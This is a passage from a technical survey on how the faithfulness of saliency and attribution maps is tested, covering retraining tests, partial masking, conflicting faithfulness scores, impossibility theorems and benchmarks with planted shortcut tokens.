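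Two popular methods, plain gradients and integrated gradients, did badly on three photograph datasets. Removing the pixels they ranked highest reduced accuracy less than removing random pixels, regardless of how many were removed. Neither method beat a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. Both had seemed to work when the network wasn't retrained after the pixels were removed. Two other methods did far better than random removal. They add noise to the image many times and combine the resulting gradient maps, either by averaging their squares or by taking their variance.

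The main cost of retraining is that it tests a different model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that pixels whose removal hurts the new networks were very likely informative to the original one too. But an artificial dataset from their own paper shows how the two can come apart. Each example has sixteen features,

xᵢ = aᵢz/10 + dᵢη + εᵢ/10

and the label depends only on whether z is positive. The terms η and εᵢ are random noise, and aᵢ is zero for twelve of the features, so only four contain information about the label. Hooker and colleagues ranked the twelve useless features first, as the worst possible map. When they removed features in that order without retraining, the accuracy of a linear model fell quickly, which made the bad map look good. With retraining, accuracy held until all twelve were gone.

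They take this as a success for ROAR. However, every feature contains a multiple of the same noise η, and a good linear model will use the "useless" features to subtract it. For example, if there are only two features, x₁ = z/10 + η and x₂ = η, then x₂ alone contains no information about the label, but x₁ − x₂ gives the answer exactly. A model that has learned this subtraction depends on x₂. With sixteen features, a retrained model can cancel the noise using whichever ones remain, so the result doesn't show that the original model depended on the ones removed. ROAR measures which features contain information about the label, but testing faithfulness requires finding out which ones a particular model used. A person's highlights could therefore do well on ROAR whatever the original model relied on.

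Retraining also gives the model new clues. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the positions of the missing pixels are informative. If a map covers a cat exactly, removing the highlighted pixels leaves a cat-shaped hole. Redundant information is another problem, because accuracy may not fall until every copy is removed.

A map's blurriness also affects its ROAR score. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that Grad-CAM's coarse heatmaps slightly outperformed a more detailed method on ROAR, and that blurring the detailed maps closed the gap. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) found that blurrier maps consistently tended to get better ROAR results on three image datasets. Processing a finished map without using the model cannot add information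 about the model, but it often improved the score. A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so removing scattered pixels leaves near-copies beside the gaps, whereas removing a solid patch removes the near-copies too.

Finally, the test requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 modified datasets and trained five networks on each, 2,700 in total. The result describes an attribution method's average performance over a dataset, so it doesn't show whether the map for one review or scan is faithful.

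### Partial masking and likely words

Other remedies keep the original model and alter the input less. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, randomly blank out parts of each word's vector, with the amount based on the word's saliency score. In their version of sufficiency, a word with a score of 0.8 keeps about 80% of its vector, and a word with a score of 0.1 keeps about 10%. For comprehensiveness, the proportions are reversed. No word has to be removed completely, and the test uses all the scores without a cut-off.

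This gives an advantage to maps with high scores overall. Huang and Chan's *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* points out that a map with an average score of 0.7 keeps about seven words' worth of a ten-word text, while one with an average of 0.3 keeps about three. The first map will usually preserve the output better, even if it ranks the words poorly. Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that all maps keep the same expected amount of text. For example, the scores 0.04 and 0.64 average 0.34, and with α = ½ they become 0.2 and 0.8, which average 0.5. The correction makes the comparison fairer, but the model still wasn't trained on half-blanked word vectors.

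Replacing a word with likely alternatives keeps the sentence natural. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, average the classifier's output over the words that could fill the gap, weighting each by its probability in that context:

m(x without word i) = Σ_w p(w | the other words) × m(x with w in place of word i)

Suppose a language model fills the blank in "A truly ___ film" with "great" (probability 0.5), "long" (0.3) or "terrible" (0.2), and the classifier gives the resulting reviews 0.90, 0.50 and 0.05. The average is 0.61, so removing "wonderful" this way lowers the classifier's output by 0.29, compared with 0.50 when the word was simply deleted. The fall is smaller partly because the sentence is intact and partly because the context already suggested praise. It now measures how much the word adds to what one could guess from the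 other words, rather than how much the classifier relies on it.

Replacing removed words with likely ones can also lower a model's accuracy more than other methods of removal. Hase and colleagues removed random words from texts in five ways and compared how much accuracy two transformers kept. Accuracy held up best when they substituted the mask token or blocked the model's attention to the removed positions. Substituting all-zero vectors was up to 10.5 percentage points worse than the mask token, and averaging over likely words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option. Since the removed words were the same each time, Hase and colleagues attribute the differences to how unusual each replacement was for the model. Likely words may also reduce accuracy because substitutes such as "terrible" can introduce evidence for the wrong label.

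*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) shows that deleting words rather than replacing them can reverse a test's verdict on a saliency map. The test keeps the top fifth of a text's words and either deletes the rest or replaces them with words from other texts, avoiding words that signal a label. It then compares the model's output with its outputs for 50 random selections of the same size. A map's win rate is the share of random selections it beats, so 50% is no better than chance. In the paper's illustration, a classifier gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78, and a map highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive". Those two words score 0.72 when the other words are deleted, with a win rate of 92%, and 0.61 when the others are replaced, with a win rate of 68%.

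Across seven language models and four English tasks, the largest gap between deletion and filler was 44 percentage points, for the attention maps of a Llama 3.2 model on e-SNLI. These maps beat random words in 86.4% of comparisons with deletion and 42.6% with filler. On long film reviews, win rates were usually higher with filler, probably because deleting four fifths of a review leaves very little to read. Basu and Chakraborty treat a result as stronger evidence when both versions agree. They also found that 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method did worse than random words under deletion, which raw comprehensiveness scores would not have revealed. These were mostly gradient maps that highlighted function words at the start of a sentence.

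They then tested whether win rates on e-SNLI correlated with overlap with human highlights. They found no detectable correlation in any of three models (all correlations were below 0.04 in size, with about 400 texts per model), so a map's overlap gave no useful indication of how it would do in the removal test.

### Training models to expect missing words

If missing words are the problem, models can be trained on texts with missing words. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every text to each training batch, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words, chosen at random. Across six datasets, accuracy on full texts fell by an average of 0.7 points. Accuracy on texts with words removed rose by as much as 22.9 points, and most of the difference between ways of removing words disappeared.

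Training models on damaged texts changed the faithfulness scores a great deal. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, Hase and colleagues searched at random for the words whose removal most reduced the model's confidence. Removing the best sets they found lowered confidence by 55.8 points in ordinary models but by only 31.6 in models trained on damaged texts. They attribute this to how easily unfamiliar inputs push an ordinary model's confidence towards 0 or 1. A high comprehensiveness score may therefore be due in large part to the model's fragility. Similarly, if a model trained with an alignment loss is more or less robust to missing words than an ordinary one, their scores will differ even if their maps are equally faithful.

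Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended the idea to any amount of masking. They left half of each training batch intact and drew a masking rate between 0% and 100% for each text in the other half, replacing that share of its tokens with the mask token. Average accuracy on intact text across 16 datasets did not fall, but training took up to about twice as long and sometimes failed to converge on two artificial reasoning tasks.

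They also checked whether masked texts had really become familiar to the models. One check masks everything, leaving the model only the text's length. The model should then do at least as well as always guessing the most common label. The specially trained models met this standard, unlike ordinary models. The other check compares the model's internal activity on masked test texts with its activity on masked validation texts, and calculates how surprising any difference is. Only models trained with masking passed consistently. Passing means the check detected no unusual activity, which doesn't prove there was none.

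With such a model, the removal test needs no retraining. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar masked the highest-scoring tokens, recomputed the map, masked the next group, and continued until nothing was left. They measured the area between the resulting accuracy curve and the curve for random masking. These are the results for short film reviews, where higher is more faithful and a negative number is worse than random:

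| Attribution method | With signs (for or against the label) | Without signs |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | −3.7 | 7.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 |
| Occlusion | 51.6 | 16.6 |

Signed maps can do better because the test then removes only the words that support the label, which may push the model to the opposite answer. Occlusion led in both columns. Madsen and colleagues expected this, since occlusion computes its map by masking words and now does so on a model that can handle masked words. The test uses the same masking operation to score the map.

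This remedy has to be applied before deployment. If a copy of a model already in use is specially trained for the test, it may rely on different words from the original, which is the main fault of ROAR. Basu and Chakraborty raise this objection to a related method that fine-tunes a model on damaged inputs only for the test. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, warn that random masking during training leaves it unclear which features to hide and how many, and may hide critical ones and harm performance. They instead train a model to output a small set of features along with its answer, and penalise it if that set alone does not lead to the same answer.

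Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, move masking to the start of training. Their 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, learns language by restoring masked tokens in texts that may have any share of tokens missing. They define faithfulness by two conditions. Validity requires that the model's training covered the kind of change used in the test. Agreement requires that the map predict the effect of a change before anyone makes it:

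|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

where Δ is the observed change in the model's output score, Δ̂ is the change one would calculate from the map, and ξ is the permitted error.

Training a model with masks makes removing words a valid test, but it does not guarantee that the map's predictions will match the changes in output. For the model f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), occlusion gives each feature a score of 1. Adding the scores predicts that the output will fall by 2 if both features are removed, but it falls only from 1 to 0. The prediction would be just as wrong if zeros had appeared throughout the model's training. Testing for a match requires removing words in combinations and comparing the falls in output with the predicted ones. The four interpretability measures that Madsen, Ismail and colleagues track as their models grow concern internal concepts, not maps of the input.

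The loss in capability seems moderate but is hard to isolate. Steerling-8B came within roughly 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. It differs from them in several other ways, including a component that routes its output through human-readable concepts.

### Human attention maps that outscored the model's own

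A result from object detection raises a different doubt about removal tests. In *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tracked people's eyes while they looked for cars, trucks and buses in traffic photographs. They combined the fixations of 49 people for one set of 160 images and 27 people for another, and blurred them into a heatmap for each image. They then ran deletion and insertion tests on these heatmaps as if they were saliency maps for two object detectors, Yolo-v5s and Faster-RCNN, although the participants knew nothing about either detector.

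In most comparisons on the insertion test, the human maps scored as more faithful than maps that gradient-based methods had computed from the detectors. The human maps also scored better on the deletion test for Yolo-v5s. For Faster-RCNN, two of the computed maps did better on deletion, but Liu and colleagues doubt that result because those maps were fragmented, which can distort the deletion score. With image classifiers, where the task was to name one main object, Grad-CAM maps scored higher than human ones, as is usual.

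Liu and colleagues conclude that detectors and people use similar information to find vehicles, and that existing attribution methods describe the detectors poorly. This is possible, since a map can be accurate even if its maker never saw the model, and a detector trained to find cars probably depends on the pixels that show cars. Gradient maps for detectors also had visible faults, such as a grid pattern in those for Faster-RCNN.

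But the test may also have favoured the human maps because of their form. Liu and colleagues began the insertion test with a black image. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) explains that spread-out maps do well from this starting point because they add useful surroundings early, while deletion favours maps that sharply pick out small regions. The human maps, made by blurring the fixations of dozens of people, are smooth and fairly broad. The computed maps were patchy, and small fragments scattered on black look even less like a photograph than one connected region does. The difference between Faster-RCNN's results on the two tests fits this explanation.

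The results for individual images are also weaker than the averages suggest. When Liu and colleagues compared computed maps image by image, a map's similarity to human attention correlated only weakly with its insertion score (0.09 for Faster-RCNN and 0.18 for Yolo-v5s) and had no detectable correlation with its deletion score. If people and detectors attended to the same details, one would expect a stronger correlation.

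Liu and colleagues next built a method, with only eight adjustable numbers, that learns how to weight and blur a detector's internal signals so that the map resembles human attention. For object detectors, it improved plausibility and most faithfulness scores, and the improvement carried over to a new set of photographs. For image classifiers, plausibility rose but faithfulness usually fell slightly. Because the method learns how much to blur, the same two explanations apply to its success with detectors.

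Simple controls could separate these possibilities. Researchers could blur every computed map as much as the human maps, or score plain boxes drawn around the vehicles. If the boxes scored as well as the human maps, the test would be measuring little more than where the vehicles are. Researchers could also test the same human maps on a second detector trained to rely on something else, such as the shadow under each car. A sound test should then give those maps a much lower score.

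A model trained to produce human-looking maps needs the same controls. A map that copies human highlights can pass a removal test without carrying any information about the model, if the model already relies on the evidence people would choose. The test is more useful when the model relies on a shortcut. For example, a network that should be counting crosses might instead get the answer from a box in the corner. If its map highlights the crosses, removing them will barely change its output, provided that the gap they leave doesn't itself disrupt the network.

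## Why faithfulness scores disagree and what has been proved about attributions

Two removal tests can rank different maps first even when both work correctly. Suppose a classifier starts every review at a 0.5 probability of being negative, adds 0.3 if the review contains "awful", "dreadful" or both, and adds 0.1 if it contains "slow". A review with all three words gets 0.9. One saliency map for this review highlights "awful" and another highlights "slow".

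| | "Awful" highlighted | "Slow" highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Output with the highlighted word alone | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Output with the highlighted word removed | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0 | 0.1 |

Sufficiency favours "awful", since that word alone brings the output close to 0.9. Comprehensiveness favours "slow", because "dreadful" makes up for a missing "awful" but no other word makes up for a missing "slow". Unfamiliar inputs, the usual objection to removal tests, don't cause this disagreement, because the rule covers every combination of words.

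A third score, infidelity, takes account of the numbers in a map as well as their order. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, defined it by treating the map as a forecast. If someone changes the input by an amount I, the map's entries φᵢ forecast that the output will fall by Σᵢ φᵢIᵢ. Infidelity is the average squared error of that forecast, so lower values are better:

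infidelity = average over I of (Σᵢ φᵢIᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

The tester chooses which changes to include, and this choice can greatly affect which map scores best. In the review, let Iᵢ be 1 for a removed word and 0 for the others. Removing one word at a time lowers the output by 0 for "awful", 0 for "dreadful" and 0.1 for "slow", so a map with these entries has an infidelity of zero. If the tester also removes "awful" and "dreadful" together, the output falls by 0.3, and no map can match all four changes. The map with the lowest infidelity now gives each of the three words 0.1.

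*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each contradict the other two. Its example is a model with four on/off features. With all four on, the output is 20. Switching off only feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1 respectively. With just two features on, the output is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for features 2 and 3, 6 for features 3 and 4, and 5 for features 1 and 4. The table compares three maps, using each map's top two features to calculate sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

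| Map entries for features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each score ranks a different map first. Infidelity here tests one feature at a time, so it ranks first the map that lists exactly how much the output falls when each of the four features is switched off alone. The same map comes last on sufficiency because features 1 and 2 produce an output of only 1 without the others. Switching a feature on never lowers the model's output, so the model is not erratic. Dividing everything by 20 would turn the outputs into probabilities without changing any ranking. The proof shows that such reversals can happen, but not how often they happen with trained networks.

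### What a map is supposed to claim

Shanklin and colleagues trace the disagreement to three choices behind any such score: which comparisons to make, how to assess the model's response to each, and how to combine the assessments. Sufficiency uses one comparison, between the full text and the highlighted words alone, and measures how much the model's output falls. Infidelity uses many comparisons and averages their squared errors. Other scores use a correlation instead of an average. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published scores in these terms, but their scheme leaves out retraining tests such as ROAR, which change the model as well as the input.

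Shanklin and colleagues think the eight scores share one idea of faithfulness, that the claim a map expresses about the model should be true. But a map does not express a definite claim. Highlighting "awful" could mean that the word is enough to produce the output, or that the output depends on it. In the example, the first claim is roughly true and the second is false. They argue that the setting has to determine which claim matters, through the form of the explanation, the rules that govern it and the purposes it serves.

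Credit decisions are one test case for attribution methods. US lenders who turn down an applicant must state the principal reasons, and these must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose the reasons. This method starts with the profile of an approved applicant, switches its factors one by one to the rejected applicant's values, and averages each factor's effect on the model's output over every possible order of switching. The factors with the largest averages are given as the reasons.

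Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the predicted risk by 4 points, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in risk if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
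| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. If the lender's figure for credit use were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it, although correcting it would help most. But ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also mislead. When either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, as with "awful" and "dreadful", correcting only one changes nothing, so both score zero.

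The setting determines some of the choices. Because the notice explains why an application fell short, Shanklin and colleagues argue for comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified. The bank's illustration used a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every measure. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to divide joint effects.

The weakness of this account is that almost any score can be matched to some question, so anyone can defend a convenient one after seeing the results. Researchers can guard against this by stating in advance what they take a map to show. If an alignment loss improves comprehensiveness but worsens sufficiency, the maps have become better evidence for one claim at the expense of another.

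### Scores that measure badly

Some of the disagreement arises because the scores themselves are unreliable. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested this with methods psychologists use to check questionnaires. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and compared four attribution methods and an edge detector that ignores the network.

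One of their scores is the average fall in confidence along a deletion curve. Input times gradient came first when they replaced deleted pixels with the average colour, but SHAP came first when they used random colours. They also ran the test removing the least important pixels first, where a good map should cause only a small fall. This reversed the ranking, and the edge detector was among the best. An edge map gives low values to large plain areas, and painting over these removes little information.

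Tomsett and colleagues then checked whether each score ranked the methods in the same order on every image. They used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means the order is the same on every image, and 0 means the orders are no more alike than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. Different scores also correlated only weakly with each other. The correlation between the removal score and a score based on changing single pixels ranged from 0 to 0.34, depending on the attribution method.

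A low alpha does not prove that a score is faulty, because one method may really explain frogs better while another explains ships better. The effect of the filling colour is harder to justify, since few users have a purpose that requires average-coloured pixels rather than random ones. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether such replacement values are part of the question or part of the measurement. Tomsett and colleagues studied a single network, so they present their results as an illustration of what can happen.

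In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) looked for the scores that work best on text. They paired maps from standard attribution methods with maps of random numbers and measured how often each score rated the computed map as more faithful, a rate they call diagnosticity. They tested a transformer and a simpler convolutional network on three datasets of film reviews and news, with 8,000 pairs for each combination.

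| Faithfulness score | Preferred the computed map (transformer) | Preferred the computed map (convolutional network) | Average model runs per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Whether confidence rises as more important words are added | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Whether removing more important words lowers confidence more | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
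| Share of words removed before the label changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the label | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

The last score does badly because removing one word rarely changes the label, and a tie counts as a failure. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which did best on average and need few runs. They also found that, for the real review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", LIME's map was the best of four by the share of words removed before the label changed and the worst by sufficiency.

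This comparison assumes that a computed map is more faithful than a random one. The assumption is not always safe, because some computed maps in Basu and Chakraborty's removal test did worse than random words. Chan and colleagues prove that the error in their estimate is smaller than ε, where ε is an upper bound on the chance that the random map in a pair is the more faithful one. If this chance were 5%, the error could exceed the gap between comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

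The favourable results also did not carry over to a later study. Zhao and Aletras found that comprehensiveness and sufficiency, in the versions they tested, gave the computed map the better score only 39% and 35% of the time. Their own versions, which blank out parts of word vectors, reached 53% and 46%. The figures are not directly comparable, because the datasets and formulas differ, but they make it hard to call any of these scores dependable in general. Different scores also ranked different attribution methods best. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends this kind of comparison to written explanations, using models edited for the purpose.

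Comparisons with random maps can rule out a score that barely depends on what the model does. They don't help us choose between comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the review with "awful" and "slow", because both scores work as intended there and disagree because they are based on different meanings of the highlight.

### Why this label and not that one?

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, identify another ambiguity in what a saliency map is meant to explain. Someone looking at the map for a dog photograph may want to know why the classifier predicted "husky", or why it predicted "husky" rather than "shih-tzu". The usual deletion test covers only the first question, because it tracks the probability of a single label.

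To see how the answers can differ, suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 0.60 probability of "husky" and a 0.30 probability of "shih-tzu".

| | Husky | Shih-tzu | Fall in "husky" | Husky's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full photograph | 0.60 | 0.30 | – | 0.30 |
| Muzzle removed | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Fur pattern removed | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

A deletion test gives a higher score to a map that highlights the muzzle, which makes the animal look like a dog of some kind. The fur pattern is the better answer to the contrastive question of why the model predicts "husky" rather than "shih-tzu", because without it "shih-tzu" scores higher than "husky".

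To test contrastive maps, Elisha and colleagues take the classifier's chosen label A and a similar runner-up B, and compute a map of the evidence for B over A. They black out the top 10% of pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and measure the area under the curve of

(probability of A) − (probability of B)

If the map is right, removing the evidence for B leaves A with a large lead. Three other scores cover groups of labels, for questions such as "why a car?", "why a sports car and not another car?" and "why a car and not a truck?"

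They applied the scores to ten combinations of attribution method and network type, using four networks and three image collections. Iterated Integrated Attributions, a method some of them had helped to develop, came first on all four scores. It came third on CDROP, an older contrastive score, and they treat this as a sign that CDROP is faulty. This assumes that their method deserved to come first. On the convolutional networks, the ordinary deletion test also put it first and ranked the other four methods in nearly the same order as the contrastive test, with two pairs of neighbours swapped. The distinction between the questions is sound, but these rankings are weak evidence that it matters in practice.

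With only two labels, such as "positive" and "negative", the distinction disappears because their probabilities sum to one, so anything that lowers one raises the other by the same amount. The distinction can matter for a dataset with three labels, such as e-SNLI. A person may highlight the words that separate "contradiction" from "neutral" while the map shows everything that supports "contradiction", and the two would then disagree even if both were accurate.

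### The impossibility theorems

The results so far concern ways of scoring maps. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask what a person can learn from the map itself. They consider a user who wants to know how a modest change in one feature would affect the model's output. For example, a rejected borrower might ask whether raising or lowering some figure would help, and a hospital might ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis.

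The main theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its entries add up to f(x) − f(b), where f(b) becomes an average if there are several baselines. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of its features, each feature's entry depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

The proof also makes two assumptions about the model and its inputs. First, the feature must be able to vary over a range around its present value, and at least part of the baseline must lie outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the family of possible models must be flexible enough to behave in any given way near the input and still vary freely further out. Ordinary neural networks meet this second condition. The proof covers continuous features, such as income or pixel brightness. Bilodeau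 and colleagues believe it would extend to features with more than a few distinct values. That extension would not cover a word that is only present or absent.

Under these assumptions, take any rule that uses only the map to decide between two kinds of local behaviour, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". Its sensitivity is the rate at which it detects the second behaviour, and its specificity is the rate at which it correctly leaves the first one alone, each for the worst-case model. The theorem states that

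sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves a total of exactly 1, so nobody can guarantee doing better than a guess.

A model with a single feature shows why. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, completeness alone fixes the map's only entry at f(2) − f(0).

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Map entry | Effect of raising the feature slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
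| The smaller of x and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | No change |
| The smaller of x and 3 − x | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |

All three models get the same map. The general proof similarly keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changes the function elsewhere to give the entry any chosen value. Two models can therefore behave identically near the input and still get very different maps.

In all three cases, the entry of 1 is the correct amount by which the output would fall if the feature returned to its baseline. It is a mistake to use the entry to predict the effect of a small change, as people do when they take a positive entry to mean that more of the feature would raise the output.

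A worst-case theorem doesn't rule out that attributions are reliable for typical models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the very simple models f(x) = axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random from a bell curve and the input at 1. For a range of baselines, any complete and linear attribution differs in sign from the slope at least a quarter of the time.

They then trained ten networks on each of five standard tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment, both at predicting whether to raise or lower a feature and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to it. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. Each image feature was a single pixel, which usually has very little effect on the output, so the image results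 may not apply to larger regions.

Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once. It is narrower than that. It does not cover methods that lack completeness or linearity, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient always answers the question correctly for small enough changes. Linear models are also safe. For larger changes, they recommend running the model many times on altered inputs. If the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, then n random trials within a distance δ detect an effect of size ε with sensitivity

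1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials give a sensitivity of 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and for ten features it is about 20,000 runs.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a different impossibility result that applies to much simpler functions. A single group of correlated features is enough to prevent an attribution with one score per feature from modelling the function. Suppose that removing either "awful" or "dreadful" alone does nothing to the output, but removing both lowers it by 0.3. No pair of separate scores can represent all of these effects, but a single score for the pair can represent the joint effect. *Sum-of-Parts* also proves a corresponding positive result for attributions to groups of features.

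Maps can also mislead by design: people can build models whose maps look harmless while their behaviour stays practically the same.

### Maps computed to win the test

If a high comprehensiveness score means that a map is faithful, one could search directly for the highest-scoring map instead of using an attribution method. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, did this for a sentiment classifier. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on how a map ranks the words, but a review of 19 words, the average in their data, has about 10¹⁷ possible rankings. They therefore built the ranking one word at a time, starting with the most important, and kept the 100 best partial rankings at each step. The search maximised comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, each averaged over every possible number of top-ranked words.

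| Map | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |

Optimising maps for a faithfulness score could make the score a worse measure of faithfulness, an instance of Goodhart's law. Zhou and Shah found little sign of this. The maps found by their search also did well on average on several other scores, and there was no strong evidence that the maps exploited quirks of the model. But the study covers only one classifier, and most of the other scores also involve deleting words, so they too rely on unfamiliar inputs. Hase and colleagues' searches had much less effect on models trained on inputs with missing words, which suggests that such searches partly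 find a model's weak spots.

Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of features that preserves a network's prediction, when the other features are held at a fixed baseline, is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Even finding a set close to the smallest is intractable in general.

Some standard methods are optimal for a particular test. Occlusion scores each word by how far the output falls without it, so it is bound to do best on a test of whether removing the top word changes the label. Yeh and colleagues similarly show that many attribution methods minimise infidelity for some choice of changes to the input. Conversely, Zhou and Shah point out that one can invent a score on which any given attribution method does best, such as closeness to its own maps. A method may therefore outscore others only because its calculation resembles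 the test. Zhou and Shah suggest judging explanations by how useful they are in later tasks. They also tested the maps they had found by search on models where they knew which evidence mattered, and these maps were competitive with those from standard methods.

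## Tests in which the right answer is known in advance

When a map does badly on a removal test, either the map or the test may be at fault. Researchers can avoid some of this doubt by building a model that relies on evidence they already know, usually by planting a shortcut in the training data, and then checking whether the map points to that evidence. Sarpong and Commey note that this gives controlled ground truth about what the model relies on, which a human rationale alone cannot provide.

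### Planted words

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted made-up tokens such as #0 and #1 in short and long film reviews and in Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or not. They used three rules to link the tokens to the labels. In the simplest, one token determines the label. In the second, the token counts only if another special token also appears. In the third, both #0 and #1 appear, and whichever comes first determines the label.

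To make an example for the third rule, the researchers picked a real text at random, chose an order for the two tokens, inserted them in that order at random positions, and replaced the original label with the one the rule required. "A slow #1 start, but a wonderful #0 film" would get label 1, regardless of the reviewer's opinion. These examples made each dataset 20% larger. For both two-token rules, they also inserted one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that a single token was not enough to determine the label.

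Bastings and colleagues then checked that the models had learned the rules. Models trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7% on test sets in which every text contained the shortcut. Models trained only on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, the same as guessing, so nothing else in those texts predicted the label. These results don't quite prove that the models trained on the mixed data ignored words like "wonderful", so the researchers also tried test sets in which the shortcut always contradicted the original label. The results were very similar.

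Their main score, precision, is the share of planted tokens that appear at the top of the map. If there are two planted tokens and the two highest-scoring words are "wonderful" and "#1", precision is ½. The table gives precision on short film reviews for BERT, a widely used transformer, and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time.

| Attribution method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one token | BERT, ordered pair |
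|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean of the vector's entries | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Input times gradient | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

The plain gradient was the best method for BERT here, although it did worst of the standard methods in Zhou and Shah's search for high-scoring maps. Its precision was at least 0.99 on seven of the nine combinations of dataset and rule, and never below 0.87. It does this well only when each word is scored by the length of its gradient vector. Scoring by the mean of the vector's entries, as some researchers had done, lets positive and negative values cancel, and precision falls below one half. The precision of integrated gradients also depends on the baseline,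 rising from 0.29 to 0.71 on BERT's one-token shortcut when the baseline was the mask token instead of zeros.

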